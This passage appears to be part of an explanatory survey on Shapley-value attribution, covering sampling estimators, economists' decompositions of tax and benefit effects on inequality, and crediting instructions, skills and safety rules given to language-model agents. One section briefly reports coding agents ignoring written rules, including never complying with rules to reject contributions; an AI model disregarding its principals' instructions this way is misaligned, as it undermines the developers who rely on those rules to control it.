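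KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, fits this regression to a sample of coalitions instead of all of them. LeverageSHAP improves the sample by favouring coalitions with more influence on the fit. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) analyses how many evaluations are needed to make all error except ordinary sampling error negligible. The number grows as n × (log n)⁴ for KernelSHAP and as n × (log n)² for LeverageSHAP. At 20 players the first expression is about nine times the second, but the constants are unknown, so this is only a rough guide to the real difference. *Verified SHAP* (2026) compared both methods with exact values for neural networks and found LeverageSHAP more accurate.

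Many estimators also simulate each coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other norms. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this works so well: Shapley values depend only on the difference between the two. For the toll,

share = ½ × [ (A(both) − A(none)) + (A(toll) − A(ban)) ] = ½ × [ 0.1 + (0.4 − 0.5) ] = 0

If the toll alone and the ban alone each achieved 0.2 more alignment, the shares would not change. The shares depend only on the difference between the two alignments, so an estimator that also models how high both are is learning unnecessary information.

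Other methods assume that most interactions are negligible. *SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* (2025) writes the game as a sum of terms for different groups of players. If only a few terms matter, the exponential sum is no longer needed, and the error depends on how much the discarded terms contributed. *SPEX* (2025) finds the important terms and gives a formula for converting them into Harsanyi dividends. In the tax model at least nine of the fifteen dividends are zero, so norms may suit this approach if the method keeps the large interactions among three or four norms.

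Fumagalli and colleagues' own estimator, OddSHAP, combines these ideas. It uses decision trees to find the most important interactions, then fits a regression with only the terms relevant to the differences between complements. They compared it with other estimators at about 100 evaluations per player, where one evaluation gives the number for one coalition. The table shows mean squared errors for four of their eight games, as a percentage of the error from random orders.

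| Estimator | Language model, 14 players | Estate data, 15 players | Image model, 16 players | IL60 data, 60 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random orders | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LeverageSHAP | 12% | 6% | 29% | 20% |
| RegressionMSR | 5% | 0.2% | 8% | 7% |
| OddSHAP | 7% | 0.01% | 11% | 1% |

A designer using random orders would need about eight times as many evaluations to match LeverageSHAP on the language model. RegressionMSR fits decision trees to the game and then corrects for their errors. It did slightly better than OddSHAP on two of these games, but *Verified SHAP* found that the accuracy of a tree-based estimator of this type varied widely when the players were inputs to neural networks.

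The newest of these methods, *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026), uses the results so far to choose which coalitions to evaluate next. It fits a statistical model that predicts the result for each untested coalition and the uncertainty of that prediction. It then evaluates the pair of complementary coalitions that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. In tests on 15 games with 13 to 111 players and budgets of 256 to 8,192 evaluations, ShapleyOG had the lowest average error at every budget and sometimes matched OddSHAP with half as many evaluations. The games where it did not do best all had at most 20 players, the size that matters here.

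Choosing coalitions this way adds computing time. Rundel and colleagues report less than a minute for up to 1,024 evaluations and about 15 minutes for 8,192 in the larger games. An earlier adaptive method took 233 to 1,634 times as long. The extra time is worthwhile when each evaluation takes at least a tenth of a second, but at a hundredth of a second OddSHAP reaches the same accuracy sooner. Evaluating a coalition of norms with 500 runs of a hundredth of a second each would take five seconds, well within the range where ShapleyOG has the advantage.

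These budgets are not directly comparable with the 250,000 runs for random orders, though. Evaluations in these tests are essentially exact, whereas a norm's alignment is always estimated with simulation noise. At 500 runs per coalition, 2,000 evaluations take a million runs, four times as many as the sampling scheme with a guaranteed error of 0.05. The designer could instead run each coalition once for the regression, and the noise would still average out if the sample of coalitions were fixed. But OddSHAP and ShapleyOG also use the results to select which interactions to include or which coalitions to try next, and noise could lead to poor selections.

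No published study seems to have tested any of these estimators on a norm set. The comparisons by Fumagalli and colleagues and by Rundel and colleagues use games from machine learning, and the sampling schemes designed for the instructions of language-model agents do not involve a simulated society. A tax model with ten norms would be a practical first test, because simulating all 1,024 coalitions takes only 512,000 runs and would provide reference shares for judging the estimates.

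## How economists credit taxes and benefits for lower inequality

Economists face the same problem with real taxes and benefits. Incomes are usually more equal after taxes and benefits than before, and a government may want to know how much of the fall in the Gini index is due to each tax or benefit. Here the taxes and benefits correspond to norms, and the fall in the Gini index corresponds to the gain in alignment. Only the scale differs, since the equality score in the simulated tax system rises by twice the fall in the Gini index.

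### From household surveys to shares

In fiscal incidence analysis, economists use household surveys to work out each household's market income, which is its income before taxes and benefits. Subtracting direct taxes and adding cash benefits gives disposable income. Subtracting sales taxes and adding price subsidies then gives consumable income, and adding the value of public schooling and health care gives final income. The Commitment to Equity Institute at Tulane University collects studies that follow a common method across many countries.

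In 1999, Anthony Shorrocks proposed using the Shapley value to divide up inequality, and he published the method in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis* (2013). For each coalition of taxes and benefits, a researcher adjusts market incomes for those measures alone and calculates the Gini index. Averaging each measure's effect over all the orders in which the measures can be added gives shares that add up to the total fall in the index. A coalition takes one calculation on the survey data, whereas the tax simulation needed 500 runs.

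An older and quicker method is to examine each tax separately. A tax is progressive if it takes a larger fraction of income from the rich than from the poor, and regressive if it does the opposite. The Kakwani index measures this by comparing the concentration of tax payments among the rich with the concentration of income. It is positive for a progressive tax and negative for a regressive one. For benefits, economists reverse the sign, so a positive index again means that the policy favours the poor.

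### A regressive tax that lowers inequality

The economist Peter Lambert showed in 1985 that this test can give the wrong answer. A regressive tax, which raises inequality by itself, can lower it in a system that also pays benefits. In an invented example, two households earn 20 and 80. A tax takes 8 from the poorer household (40% of its earnings) and 24 from the richer one (30%), and a transfer gives the whole 32 to the poorer household.

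| In force | Poorer household | Richer household | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 80 | 0.300 |
| Tax only | 12 | 56 | 0.324 |
| Transfer only | 52 | 80 | 0.106 |
| Both | 44 | 56 | 0.060 |

The tax raises the Gini index by 0.024 when it comes before the transfer and lowers the index by 0.046 when it comes after. Once the poorer household has received the transfer, the tax takes 15% of that household's income and 30% of the richer household's, so it is then in effect progressive.

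Lambert's formula gives the same result, provided that no households change places in the income ranking:

fall in Gini = (t × K_tax + b × K_benefit) / (1 − t + b)

Here t and b are total taxes and total benefits as fractions of market income, and K is the Kakwani index. In the example, t and b are both 0.32, K_tax is −0.05 and K_benefit is 0.80. Adding the tax lowers the numerator slightly, from 0.256 to 0.240, but it lowers the denominator from 1.32 to 1, because the transfer now makes up a larger part of a smaller total income. The tax helps whenever

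K_tax > −b / (1 + b) × K_benefit

The right-hand side is −0.194, the negative of the fall in the Gini index from the transfer alone. The tax could therefore be much more regressive and still reduce inequality.

The Shapley value credits the tax with ½ × (−0.024) + ½ × 0.046 = 0.011 and the transfer with 0.229, which add up to the full fall of 0.240. The leave-one-out effects, measured here in points of the Gini index, are 0.046 for the tax and 0.264 for the transfer, which add up to 0.310.

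These numbers assume that the household would still get its transfer without the tax. Enami, Larroulet and Lustig (2022), in *How Accurate is the Kakwani Index*, call the missing revenue "manna from heaven". In the simulated tax system, however, the fund is empty without the tax norm. If the household's transfer also depended on the tax, the transfer alone would leave the index at 0.300, and the tax's share would rise from 0.011 to 0.108. A regressive tax can therefore get almost none of the credit or nearly half of it, depending on whether the transfer would still be paid without the tax.

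Enami and colleagues used 87 country studies from the Commitment to Equity data to check how often the Kakwani index has the wrong sign for a tax or benefit's effect on inequality. The index had the right sign in nearly all cases for direct taxes, cash benefits and subsidies. But in 22 studies, indirect taxes such as sales taxes were regressive and still lowered inequality.

That quarter of the sample contains some double counting, because many surveys appear twice, once with old-age pensions treated as deferred earnings and once with them treated as government transfers. The 22 cases come from 12 countries. Most of the effects are also tiny. Removing the indirect taxes would raise the Gini index by 0.018 in Ivory Coast and 0.009 in South Africa, but by no more than 0.003 anywhere else. The 22 cases may not all illustrate Lambert's point, since a tax that changes the ranking of households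 can also produce a misleading index, and Enami and colleagues could not separate the two causes.

They did find evidence that the rest of the system matters. On average, each tenth of the population paid a similar share of the indirect taxes whether the index was right or wrong, so looking at who paid the tax would not have revealed the misleading cases. When pensions counted as deferred earnings, the poorest tenth paid about 2% and the richest tenth 38% or 39% in both groups of studies.

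### Iran, measured both ways

*Fiscal policy, inequality, and poverty in Iran* (Enami, Lustig and Taqdiri, 2019) uses a survey of about 38,500 households from 2011–12. A few months earlier, Iran had replaced its energy and bread subsidies with the Targeted Subsidy Program, an equal cash payment to everyone. The whole fiscal system lowered the Gini index by 0.0854, from 0.4286 for market income to 0.3432 for final income. The table shows how much higher the Gini index for final income would be without each measure.

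| Tax or benefit | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|
| Targeted Subsidy Program | 0.0465 |
| Public education | 0.0226 |
| Public health care | 0.0177 |
| Social assistance | 0.0040 |
| Income tax | 0.0019 |
| Education fees | 0.0018 |
| Employers' health insurance contributions | 0.0009 |
| Employees' health insurance contributions | 0.0004 |
| Food transfers | slightly negative |
| Sales taxes | −0.0025 |
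| Health fees | −0.0075 |

These effects add up to 0.0858, almost exactly the total fall, but the match is partly coincidence and doesn't show that the measures hardly interact. The effects of the four education and health items add up to 0.0346, whereas removing all four together would raise the index by less than 0.03. Other interactions happen to offset this difference.

The published figures are also enough to estimate Shapley values for three broad groups: direct taxes, direct transfers and sales taxes. Together these bring the Gini index down to 0.3712, the figure for consumable income. Without the transfers it would be 0.4323, so that is the index for the coalition of direct and sales taxes. The same reasoning gives the index for seven of the eight coalitions.

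The missing one is sales taxes alone. When direct taxes are already in force, sales taxes raise the index by 0.0054, from 0.4269 to 0.4323. Direct taxes make little difference to this effect in the coalitions with transfers, so 0.0054 is a reasonable estimate for sales taxes alone too. Their share is then:

1/3 × (−0.0054) + 1/6 × (−0.0054) + 1/6 × (−0.0025) + 1/3 × (−0.0026) ≈ −0.0040

| Group | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley share |
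|---|---|---|
| Direct taxes and contributions | 0.0028 | 0.0023 |
| Direct transfers | 0.0611 | 0.0591 |
| Sales taxes | −0.0026 | −0.0040 |
| Sum | 0.0613 | 0.0574 |

The choice of method barely matters for transfers, but sales taxes look about 50% more harmful under the Shapley value. This is because it also takes into account the case where Iran has no cash transfers, in which sales taxes would do twice as much harm. This is a milder form of Lambert's effect, since the transfers reduce the harm from a regressive tax but don't turn it into a benefit.

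Abdelkhalek and Boccanfuso (2023), in *Is the Moroccan Fiscal System Progressive*, applied Shorrocks's decomposition directly, using a 2019 household survey. Their figures appear to be percentages of the total fall in the Gini index. Primary and secondary schooling get 47.8% of the credit and the income tax 38.9%. Subsidies on flour, sugar and gas get 3.9%, health care 1.0% and higher education 0.4%, while value-added tax works in the other direction, at 3.3%. (One passage lists the income tax among the measures that increase inequality, which contradicts both its share and their conclusion.)

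Iran's income tax has a leave-one-out effect of only about 2% of the total fall in inequality. The difference in method probably explains little of this gap, since the two measures gave similar results for direct taxes in Iran. The countries and the lists of taxes and benefits also differ.

### Why fiscal researchers often leave one out

Commitment to Equity researchers usually report the leave-one-out effect. They call it the "marginal contribution" of a tax, although it is only the contribution to the coalition of all other measures. In their study of Iran, Enami and colleagues acknowledge that these effects need not add up to the total, but they say this has no implications for policy makers. A government decides whether to add, change or abolish a particular measure, so it needs to compare the system before and after.

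Economists can use the same comparison to assess a reform. Enami and colleagues simulated a version of the cash programme that paid nothing to the richest 40% and about 60% more to the poorest 30%. It would have cost less than the real programme and lowered the Gini index for consumable income from 0.3712 to 0.3312. The government could not have learned this from the existing programme's Shapley share.

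The leave-one-out effect is also closer to what researchers can observe. Incidence studies usually assume that people earn and buy the same amounts whatever the state does. That may be reasonable in the short run if one small tax is removed, but it is much harder to believe for a country with no taxes or benefits. Yet the Shapley value gives the effect of adding a measure to such a country as much weight as the effect of removing it from the full system.

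Hierro, Gómez-Alvarez and Atienza (2012), in *The Contribution of US Taxes and Social Transfers to Income Redistribution*, defend the Shapley value because it makes the contributions of different measures add up. It also treats the measures symmetrically, without requiring a choice of order. They find that earlier calculations for the United States undervalued the redistributive effects of both taxes and transfers, particularly taxes. In a later article on health care finance, *A Consistent Decomposition of the Redistributive, Vertical, and Horizontal Effects* (2014), they note that totals can come out too high or too low.

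This answer suits someone who has to explain an entire fall in inequality, but making the parts add up does not remove the interaction that caused the mismatch. *Decomposition of the Gini Inequality Coefficient Using the Shapley Value Approach* (Pezer, Stanić and Perić, 2019) reports this objection from Chantreuil and colleagues, who argue that researchers need to account for interactions between income sources. *Inequality decomposition values*, which also uses the Shapley value for income sources, describes the choice in its subtitle as a trade-off between "marginality and efficiency", where efficiency means that the contributions add up.

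Many tax reforms change a rate slightly rather than abolish a tax. *Contributions of taxes and benefits to vertical, horizontal and redistributive effects* (Urban, 2012) therefore measures the effect of adding a small percentage of each tax or benefit, both to the existing system and to a system with no taxes or benefits. In the two-household example, making the tax 1% larger when the transfer is in place lowers the Gini index by about 0.0006, which is the figure a government needs when adjusting an existing tax. Introducing 1% of the tax when neither measure exists raises the index by about 0.0002.

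### Grouping the inputs of an economic model

Economists also use Shapley values to interpret models that do include behaviour. For example, they might simulate how people work and save over their lives, and ask how much of a change in wealth inequality comes from wages, taxes or house prices. The usual practice is to switch off one factor after another, but the results then depend on the order. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) recommend Shapley values for such models in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*.

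Each coalition may require solving the whole model again, so more players mean more computation. Audoly and colleagues suggest grouping inputs that move together, such as all prices or all initial conditions, and treating each group as a player. They cite Kwon, Lee and Pouliot (2024), who applied group Shapley values to a Roy model, in which workers choose between occupations according to what they could earn in each. Kwon and colleagues also pointed out the link between the Shapley value and least squares, which the regression estimators for large norm sets use.

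To calculate group values, the researcher switches all the inputs in a group together between their baseline and actual settings. With twelve inputs in three groups, this means solving the model 2³ = 8 times instead of 2¹² = 4,096. Efficiency and symmetry still hold, with groups in place of single inputs.

The results do not show how much each input contributed within its group. Guillermo Owen's extension of the Shapley value can show this by dividing each group's credit among its members, using only orders in which the members of a group are switched on one after another. For three groups of four inputs, the model must be solved 176 times, because at most one group is partly switched on at a time.

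Grouping some players can change the credit that goes to the others, as merging detection with the fine would have done in the tax system designed for fairness. In Iran, grouping direct and sales taxes makes almost no difference. The transfers' share stays at 0.0591, and the taxes' combined share is −0.0017, the same as the sum of their separate shares. But direct taxes lower inequality and sales taxes raise it, so a government that saw only the combined figure might cut the wrong tax.

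### Real incomes and a given measure of inequality

Fiscal studies begin with incomes that people reported in surveys, whereas Montes and Sierra drew initial wealth at random. Survey data contain errors, but they make the shares informative about a particular country. The studies also cover a single year, so they miss how taxes and redistribution build on one another over time, as they do over the simulation's ten rounds.

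Incidence studies, like the tax simulation, assume that behaviour stays fixed, and this limitation matters more in a real country. After Iran cut its energy subsidies, people used less energy. The survey that Enami and colleagues used took place after the reform, so they could rely on it to reflect such adjustments. They had no such data for their hypothetical removal of the cash payments.

Incidence researchers use the Gini index or another established measure of inequality rather than asking a designer to define equality. This makes their results easier to compare, but the choice of measure still matters. In rural Morocco, Abdelkhalek and Boccanfuso found that public education and health care lowered the Gini index by 28% and the Theil index, another measure of inequality, by 36%. They also found that the income tax slightly reduced the urban poverty rate, although it gave nobody any money.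 This happened because they had set the poverty line relative to typical incomes, and the tax lowered the line enough to move some people above it.

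## Crediting written instructions given to language-model agents

Language-model agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps by calling a language model, usually work from written instructions. A coding agent, for example, might read a file that lists which tests to run and which folders to leave alone. Such a file resembles a norm set because it consists of separate rules that affect one another, and a developer can delete any of them and rerun the agent. In 2026, several research groups computed Shapley values for instructions this way. They mostly scored how often the agent completed its task, so their results test the attribution method and not value alignment.

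### Rules that an agent may ignore

In the tax simulation, a switched-on norm always takes effect, but a written instruction works only if the agent follows it. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) cites one evaluation in which agents complied with individual instructions about 80% to 86% of the time. In another, four models never complied with rules that called for rejecting a contribution to an open-source project, even when the prompt contained the exact text of the rule.

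A rule gets a share of 0 if the agent always ignores it or if obeying it makes no difference. The share alone doesn't show which is the case, but the developer should probably reword or enforce a rule that is ignored and delete one that makes no difference.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a possible null norm. It compares two versions of an agent that helps people reflect, and an instruction included in only one version's prompt made no difference to the agent's behaviour. But this is a single comparison with two different groups of users, not a test of every coalition.

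Instructions also interact. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) computes exact Shapley values from all 32 subsets of five instruction components and finds 183 cases in which a component contributed more when added to a larger set than to one of its subsets. A developer who adds the most useful component at each step can therefore miss the best combination. The interference between components also reversed between a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, so the Shapley values hold only for the model on which they were computed.

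### Every subset of a skill

A skill is a written procedure that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillShapley*, treat the steps of a skill as players. They divide the text by hand into blocks that make sense on their own, such as a decision rule or a code example. To switch a step off, they delete its block and leave the rest unchanged and in its original order. They always keep any accompanying scripts and the header that lets the agent find the skill.

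Their score is the success rate on three test cases, so it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. They tested every subset of steps for three skills from SkillsBench, a collection of skills with automatic checks:

| Skill | Steps | Coalitions | Agent runs | Coalitions allowed for estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in offer letters | 10 | 1,024 | 3,072 | 300 |
| Repairing a factory schedule | 9 | 512 | 1,536 | 243 |
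| Turning dialogue into a graph | 11 | 2,048 | 6,144 | 363 |

Liu and colleagues do not name the language model. They ran it in OpenHands, a software framework for agents, at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's answers vary least.

The exact shares differed clearly from step to step, while many leave-one-out losses were tied. Each loss is the full skill's score minus the score without that step, which can take only four values, so ten steps have at most four different losses and ties are unavoidable. A share averages hundreds of score differences, which makes ties rare but doesn't make small gaps between shares meaningful.

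In the offer-letter skill, for instance, a sentence explaining that a problem "happens due to spell-check, formatting changes, or Word's internal XML structure" had a share of −0.0194. The full skill's score counts towards every step's share with a weight of 1/10. If one of the full skill's three test cases had had the opposite result, every share would have moved by 1/3 × 1/10 = 0.033, so the negative share is too small to show that the sentence does harm. In the scheduling skill, the step that tells the agent when to try another machine instead of keeping the original one had a more reliable share of 0.1155.

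These two steps fit a pattern that Liu and colleagues found in all three skills. Steps with high shares connected a condition to an action, while steps with low shares were often correct but did not affect what the agent did next.

To check the rankings, Liu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked steps first and found that success fell fastest when they followed the Shapley ranking. However, they measured success as the average over all coalitions without the removed steps. For the first step removed, this gives:

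fall in average success = ½ × (the step's average contribution, with all coalitions weighted equally)

Apart from the weights, the right-hand side is half the step's Shapley value, so the test favours the Shapley ranking almost by construction. Either of the two equivalent identity checks described earlier was enough for the full 0.5. Removing one lowers the average over coalitions from 0.375 to 0.25, but deleting it from the full set leaves the 0.5 unchanged.

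Liu and colleagues suggest deleting one or two low-share steps and testing the result, but don't report doing so. They found that the amount of text the agent processed in the dialogue task depended only weakly on how many steps they kept, so a shorter skill may not be much cheaper to run.

For longer skills, they offer an estimator that tests at most 3n² coalitions for n steps, or 1,200 of about a million for twenty steps. It first tests the empty set, the full set, the single steps and the sets with one step missing. It then prioritises coalitions that differ by one step from many it has already tested, especially where contributions vary most. In their plots, it came closer to the exact shares than four other estimators that tested equally few coalitions, but they give no figures for the error. They describe its estimates as biased and suited to ranking steps rather than measuring their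 contributions precisely.

### A fine that needs its rule

Some of the subsets that Liu and colleagues tested may contain a step that refers to a deleted step. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Is a Skill Worth?* that testing such a subset measures how well an agent copes with a broken document. They allow only subsets in which every part of a skill comes with the parts it needs. Safety policies have dependencies too, and *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for models that enforce such policies, treats resolving these dependencies as harder than understanding single rules.

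Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern adapted the Shapley value to this situation in 1992. As Algaba and van den Brink (2019), in *The Shapley Value and Games with Hierarchies*, explain, their version averages only over admissible orders, in which no player enters before the players it depends on:

share of norm i = (1 / number of admissible orders) × Σ over admissible orders of [ A(norms before i, plus i) − A(norms before i) ]

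For example, suppose that in the invented game with a tax, detection and a fine, the fine is written as "60% of the unpaid tax". This makes no sense without a tax rule, so the tax must come before the fine, which leaves three of the six orders. Alignment is −0.4 with the tax alone or with the tax and the fine, 0 with the tax and detection, and 0.6 with all three.

| Order | Change from tax | Change from detection | Change from fine |
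|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, fine, detection | −0.4 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Tax, detection, fine | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Detection, tax, fine | 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Average | −0.27 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The ordinary shares were 0, 0.4 and 0.2. The new shares also add up to 0.6, but the tax's share is now negative because the tax has to come early, when it does harm. The fine comes late, when it can do some good, so its share has doubled.

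Precedence constraints can make a necessary rule look worthless. If a rule and its fine achieve 1 together and nothing separately, the only admissible order adds the rule first, which gives the rule a share of 0 and the fine a share of 1. But deleting the rule would lose the whole gain, because the fine is meaningless without it. This set is monotone, so even in monotone sets, a share of 0 is no longer a safe reason to delete a rule once precedence constraints apply.

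Algaba and van den Brink also object that rules with no effect can change the shares of other rules. Suppose two rules are both necessary for a gain of 1, and neither depends on the other. Each gets 1/2. If the designer adds a useless footnote that depends on the first rule, the first rule enters after the second in only one of the three admissible orders, so its share falls to 1/3. With a chain of eight useless footnotes, each dependent on the one before, it falls to 1/10. A later version of the formula avoids this by excluding irrelevant players when it splits each Harsanyi dividend.

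The permission value, which also dates from 1992, treats a rule as absent whenever something it needs is missing, then averages over all orders as usual. In the invented game, the fine already has no effect without the tax, so the shares stay at 0, 0.4 and 0.2. A rule and a fine that only work together get 0.5 each. This method also avoids broken documents, because the designer tests only the largest valid part of each subset. It seems the better choice for designers who want prerequisites to share the credit for the rules that depend on them.

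### Valuing a skill with its structure intact

In Li and colleagues' method, SkillSV, a program divides the skill into units, usually one per item in a top-level list, and treats scripts and other attached files as units too. It then looks for dependencies, such as links to other sections, references to files, or code that uses names defined elsewhere. Units from the same section must also enter consecutively, much as group members do in Owen's extension of the Shapley value.

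This leaves many possible orders. The program draws one by repeatedly picking at random from the sections or units whose prerequisites are already in place, so the orders are not all equally likely. In the invented game, the first pick would be either the tax or detection. Starting with detection leaves only one possible order, so that order has a probability of 1/2, and the other two have 1/4 each. The shares become −0.20 for the tax, 0.35 for detection and 0.45 for the fine. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a different way of drawing orders would define a different value.

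Li and colleagues switch a unit off either by deleting its text or by replacing it with neutral filler of the same length. Deletion removes information but also shortens the prompt, which might itself help the agent. The difference between the two shares therefore estimates how much a unit hurts performance by taking up space, provided that the filler has no other effect. They used both methods only for OfficeQA, a test of questions about documents, where the effect of length was smaller than the effect of deletion.

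Li and colleagues used an agent running on GPT-5.5 to test skills that automatic optimisers had written for OfficeQA and three other benchmarks: LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics), SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) and ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). The score was the average result on tasks that a program could check. For each skill, they drew 12 orders of its units and ran every partial skill in each order on the same eight tasks. The spreadsheet skill has 49 units, so it would need about 4,800 agent runs without early stopping. Early stopping reduces the number of runs by ending an order once the score is within 0.05 of the full skill's and giving all later units 0 for that order. It can therefore miss a later unit that would have done harm.

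Li and colleagues could not compute exact values, because 49 units have more than 500 trillion subsets, so they built artificial skills with known interactions. SkillSV credited both members of a redundant pair, while leave-one-out credited neither. SkillSV also correctly split the gain from a complementary pair, which leave-one-out counted twice. In the real spreadsheet skill, they also found two units such that the agent could do without either one, but not without both.

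They then compared the sum of the shares with the measured gain from the skill's content:

| Benchmark | Units | Measured gain | Sum of shares | Sum of leave-one-out losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath | 16 | 0.150 | 0.146 | −0.125 |
| OfficeQA | 25 | 0.198 | 0.188 | 0.875 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 49 | 0.500 | 0.479 | −0.500 |
| ALFWorld | 48 | 0.050 | 0.052 | −0.500 |

The close match in the middle columns mainly shows that the sampled tasks were representative. It is weaker evidence of correct crediting than it looks, because the telescoping sum would make the total about right even if the credit had gone to the wrong units.

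The leave-one-out totals are all multiples of 1/8, which suggests that each loss was computed from only eight tasks. The sums of shares match multiples of 1/96 after rounding, as expected from 12 orders with eight tasks each. Part of SkillSV's advantage over leave-one-out may therefore come from having twelve times as much data.

### What happened when low-share units went

Li and colleagues deleted units from the full skill, starting with the lowest share, and measured the score on new tasks. They also removed any unit that depended on a deleted one. Across the four benchmarks, scores stayed higher with this deletion order than with orders based on leave-one-out losses, a language model's judgement or random choice. The area under the curve of scores was larger by 0.026, 0.049 and 0.082 respectively, and none of the 95% confidence intervals for these differences included zero.

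In a second test, an editor received the skill and its shares and could delete, merge or shorten units. The table shows the results on new tasks, with scores in percent.

| Benchmark | Text kept | Score before | Score after | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath | 96% | 61.3 | 56.5 | −14.5 to +4.8 |
| OfficeQA | 80% | 64.0 | 65.1 | −7.0 to +9.3 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 57% | 73.6 | 73.6 | −5.0 to +5.0 |
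| ALFWorld | 42% | 89.1 | 87.5 | −9.4 to +4.7 |

Li and colleagues call this compression "lossless" because none of the changes is statistically significant. The spreadsheet result supports them best, since that skill's content raises the score by about 50 points and the shorter version probably lost no more than 5 of them. In ALFWorld, the content adds only 5 to 10 points, so a loss of 9.4 could cancel most or all of the benefit. The LiveMath interval is also consistent with losing nearly the whole gain. Li and colleagues report no comparison with an editor who hadn't seen the shares, so it is unclear how much the shares contributed.

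### Random answers and shortcuts

Besides showing that stored results keep the total exact, Naudot and colleagues checked which other properties of the Shapley value hold when a language model's answers vary at random:

| Method | Shares add up to the total | Equal contributions get equal shares | No contribution gets a share of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, new answer every time | No | Yes | Yes |
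| Shapley value, stored answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns refer to measured scores, so an instruction with no real effect can get a positive or negative share if the answers vary by chance. Averaging several answers for each coalition reduces this error.

The sliding window is a shortcut that computes Shapley values for a few neighbouring parts of the prompt at a time, with everything outside the window switched on. The window moves along by one part at a time, and the method averages each part's values over the windows that contain it. This can give equally useful instructions different shares only because of their positions in the prompt. Suppose a prompt has three instructions, where either of the first two is enough for a score of 1 and the third does nothing. With a window of two, the first instruction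 gets 1/2. The second gets 1/2 in the first window but 0 in the next, where the first instruction is always on, so its average is 1/4.

Naudot and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to compare these methods on prompts that listed a patient's symptoms. Results from stored answers stayed closest to the standard Shapley calculation. Leave-one-out results fluctuated, and results from a window of three fell in between.

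*Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner* (2026) takes another shortcut. It credits the rules in an agent's memory and makes the agent retrieve high-share rules more often, but it scores any untried subset of rules as 0. If the agent scores 0.8 with one rule and hasn't tried that rule together with a second, the second appears to lower the score by 0.8. The problem disappears only if the agent tries every subset.

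The choice of score can also rule out certain findings. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) credits an agent's tools, such as a calculator, by how similar the agent's answers with only some of the tools are to its answer with all of them. Because the full set of tools has the highest possible score by definition, this method cannot show that removing a tool would improve the answer.

### Written safety rules

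No published study appears to have computed Shapley values for written safety rules, policies or constitutional principles using an alignment score. The closest papers each cover part of the task. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) computes exact shares from all 512 coalitions of nine players and scores the coalitions with reward models, which rate a language model's answers. Its players, however, are sources of training data, not rules. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) turns the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models into separately scored criteria with adjustable weights. A designer could use such criteria as semantics functions and delete principles, singly or in groups, to see how the scores change.

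Shares based on task success can't replace shares based on value alignment. Suppose an agent that tidies a shared drive has one rule for finding duplicates and another that requires it to ask before deleting anything. The second rule can only slow the agent down or leave tasks unfinished, so it may get a negative share for task success, and a developer who used that share to decide which rules to keep would remove it.

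An alignment score would not be enough either if no test case called for the rule. If only one task in a hundred involves a file that somebody still needs, three randomly chosen tasks will miss that situation 97% of the time. The rule would then get a share of about 0, however much damage it prevents when such a file does come up. Designers would have to include such situations deliberately and decide how much weight to give them, and the shares would depend on that decision.

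## Shortening a list of principles and revising norms

A designer with a long list of norms may want to drop some and adjust others. An obvious way to start is to rank the norms by share and cut the lowest, and the tests on agent skills gave this approach some support. But a norm's share is an average over many norm sets, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of removing that norm from a particular set.

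### The norm with the smallest share

Suppose that norms A and B are duplicates. Either one raises alignment from 0 to 0.6, and adding the other changes nothing. Norm C adds 0.25 to any coalition, so all three together reach 0.85. A adds 0.6 if it joins before B and nothing if it joins after, and the same holds for B, so each has a share of 0.3. C has a share of 0.25.

C has the smallest share, yet cutting it lowers alignment by 0.25. Cutting A changes nothing, because B has the same effect. For a designer who wants to remove exactly one norm, the relevant quantity is the leave-one-out loss, which is the change that the removal would cause. Calculating it for all n norms takes only n + 1 alignments, one for the full set and one for each set with a norm missing.

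The losses are misleading if the designer removes several norms at once. A and B each have a loss of 0, but removing both lowers alignment by 0.6. The designer can avoid this by measuring the losses again after each removal, because B's loss rises to 0.6 once A is gone. Going from 20 norms to 15 this way requires computing 1 + 20 + 19 + 18 + 17 + 16 = 91 alignments.

| Norms to keep | Highest shares | Highest losses, measured once | Losses measured after each cut |
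|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A and B: 0.60 | A and C: 0.85 | A and C: 0.85 |
| One | A: 0.60 | C: 0.25 | A: 0.60 |

Cutting one norm at a time can still miss an improvement. For example, a marketplace might require sellers to label goods in an outdated format and buyers to search in the same format. Removing either rule alone would stop buyers and sellers from finding each other, so both rules have a high loss, even if removing both would be best.

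The last row of the table shows why shares can be useful. When only one norm can stay, ranking by share finds the right one and a single round of losses does not, because the shares take into account what A would do without B. The same reasoning applies when the designer doesn't know which other norms will survive. If B has a probability p of staying in force, then

expected contribution of A = 0.6 × (1 − p)

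B comes before A in half of all orders, so A's share corresponds to p = 1/2, an even chance that B stays. On that assumption, A is worth slightly more than C. But if B is 90% certain to stay, A's expected contribution is only 0.06. Shares are suitable when a designer has no idea what the future norm set will be, but a designer who knows more can do better by using realistic probabilities.

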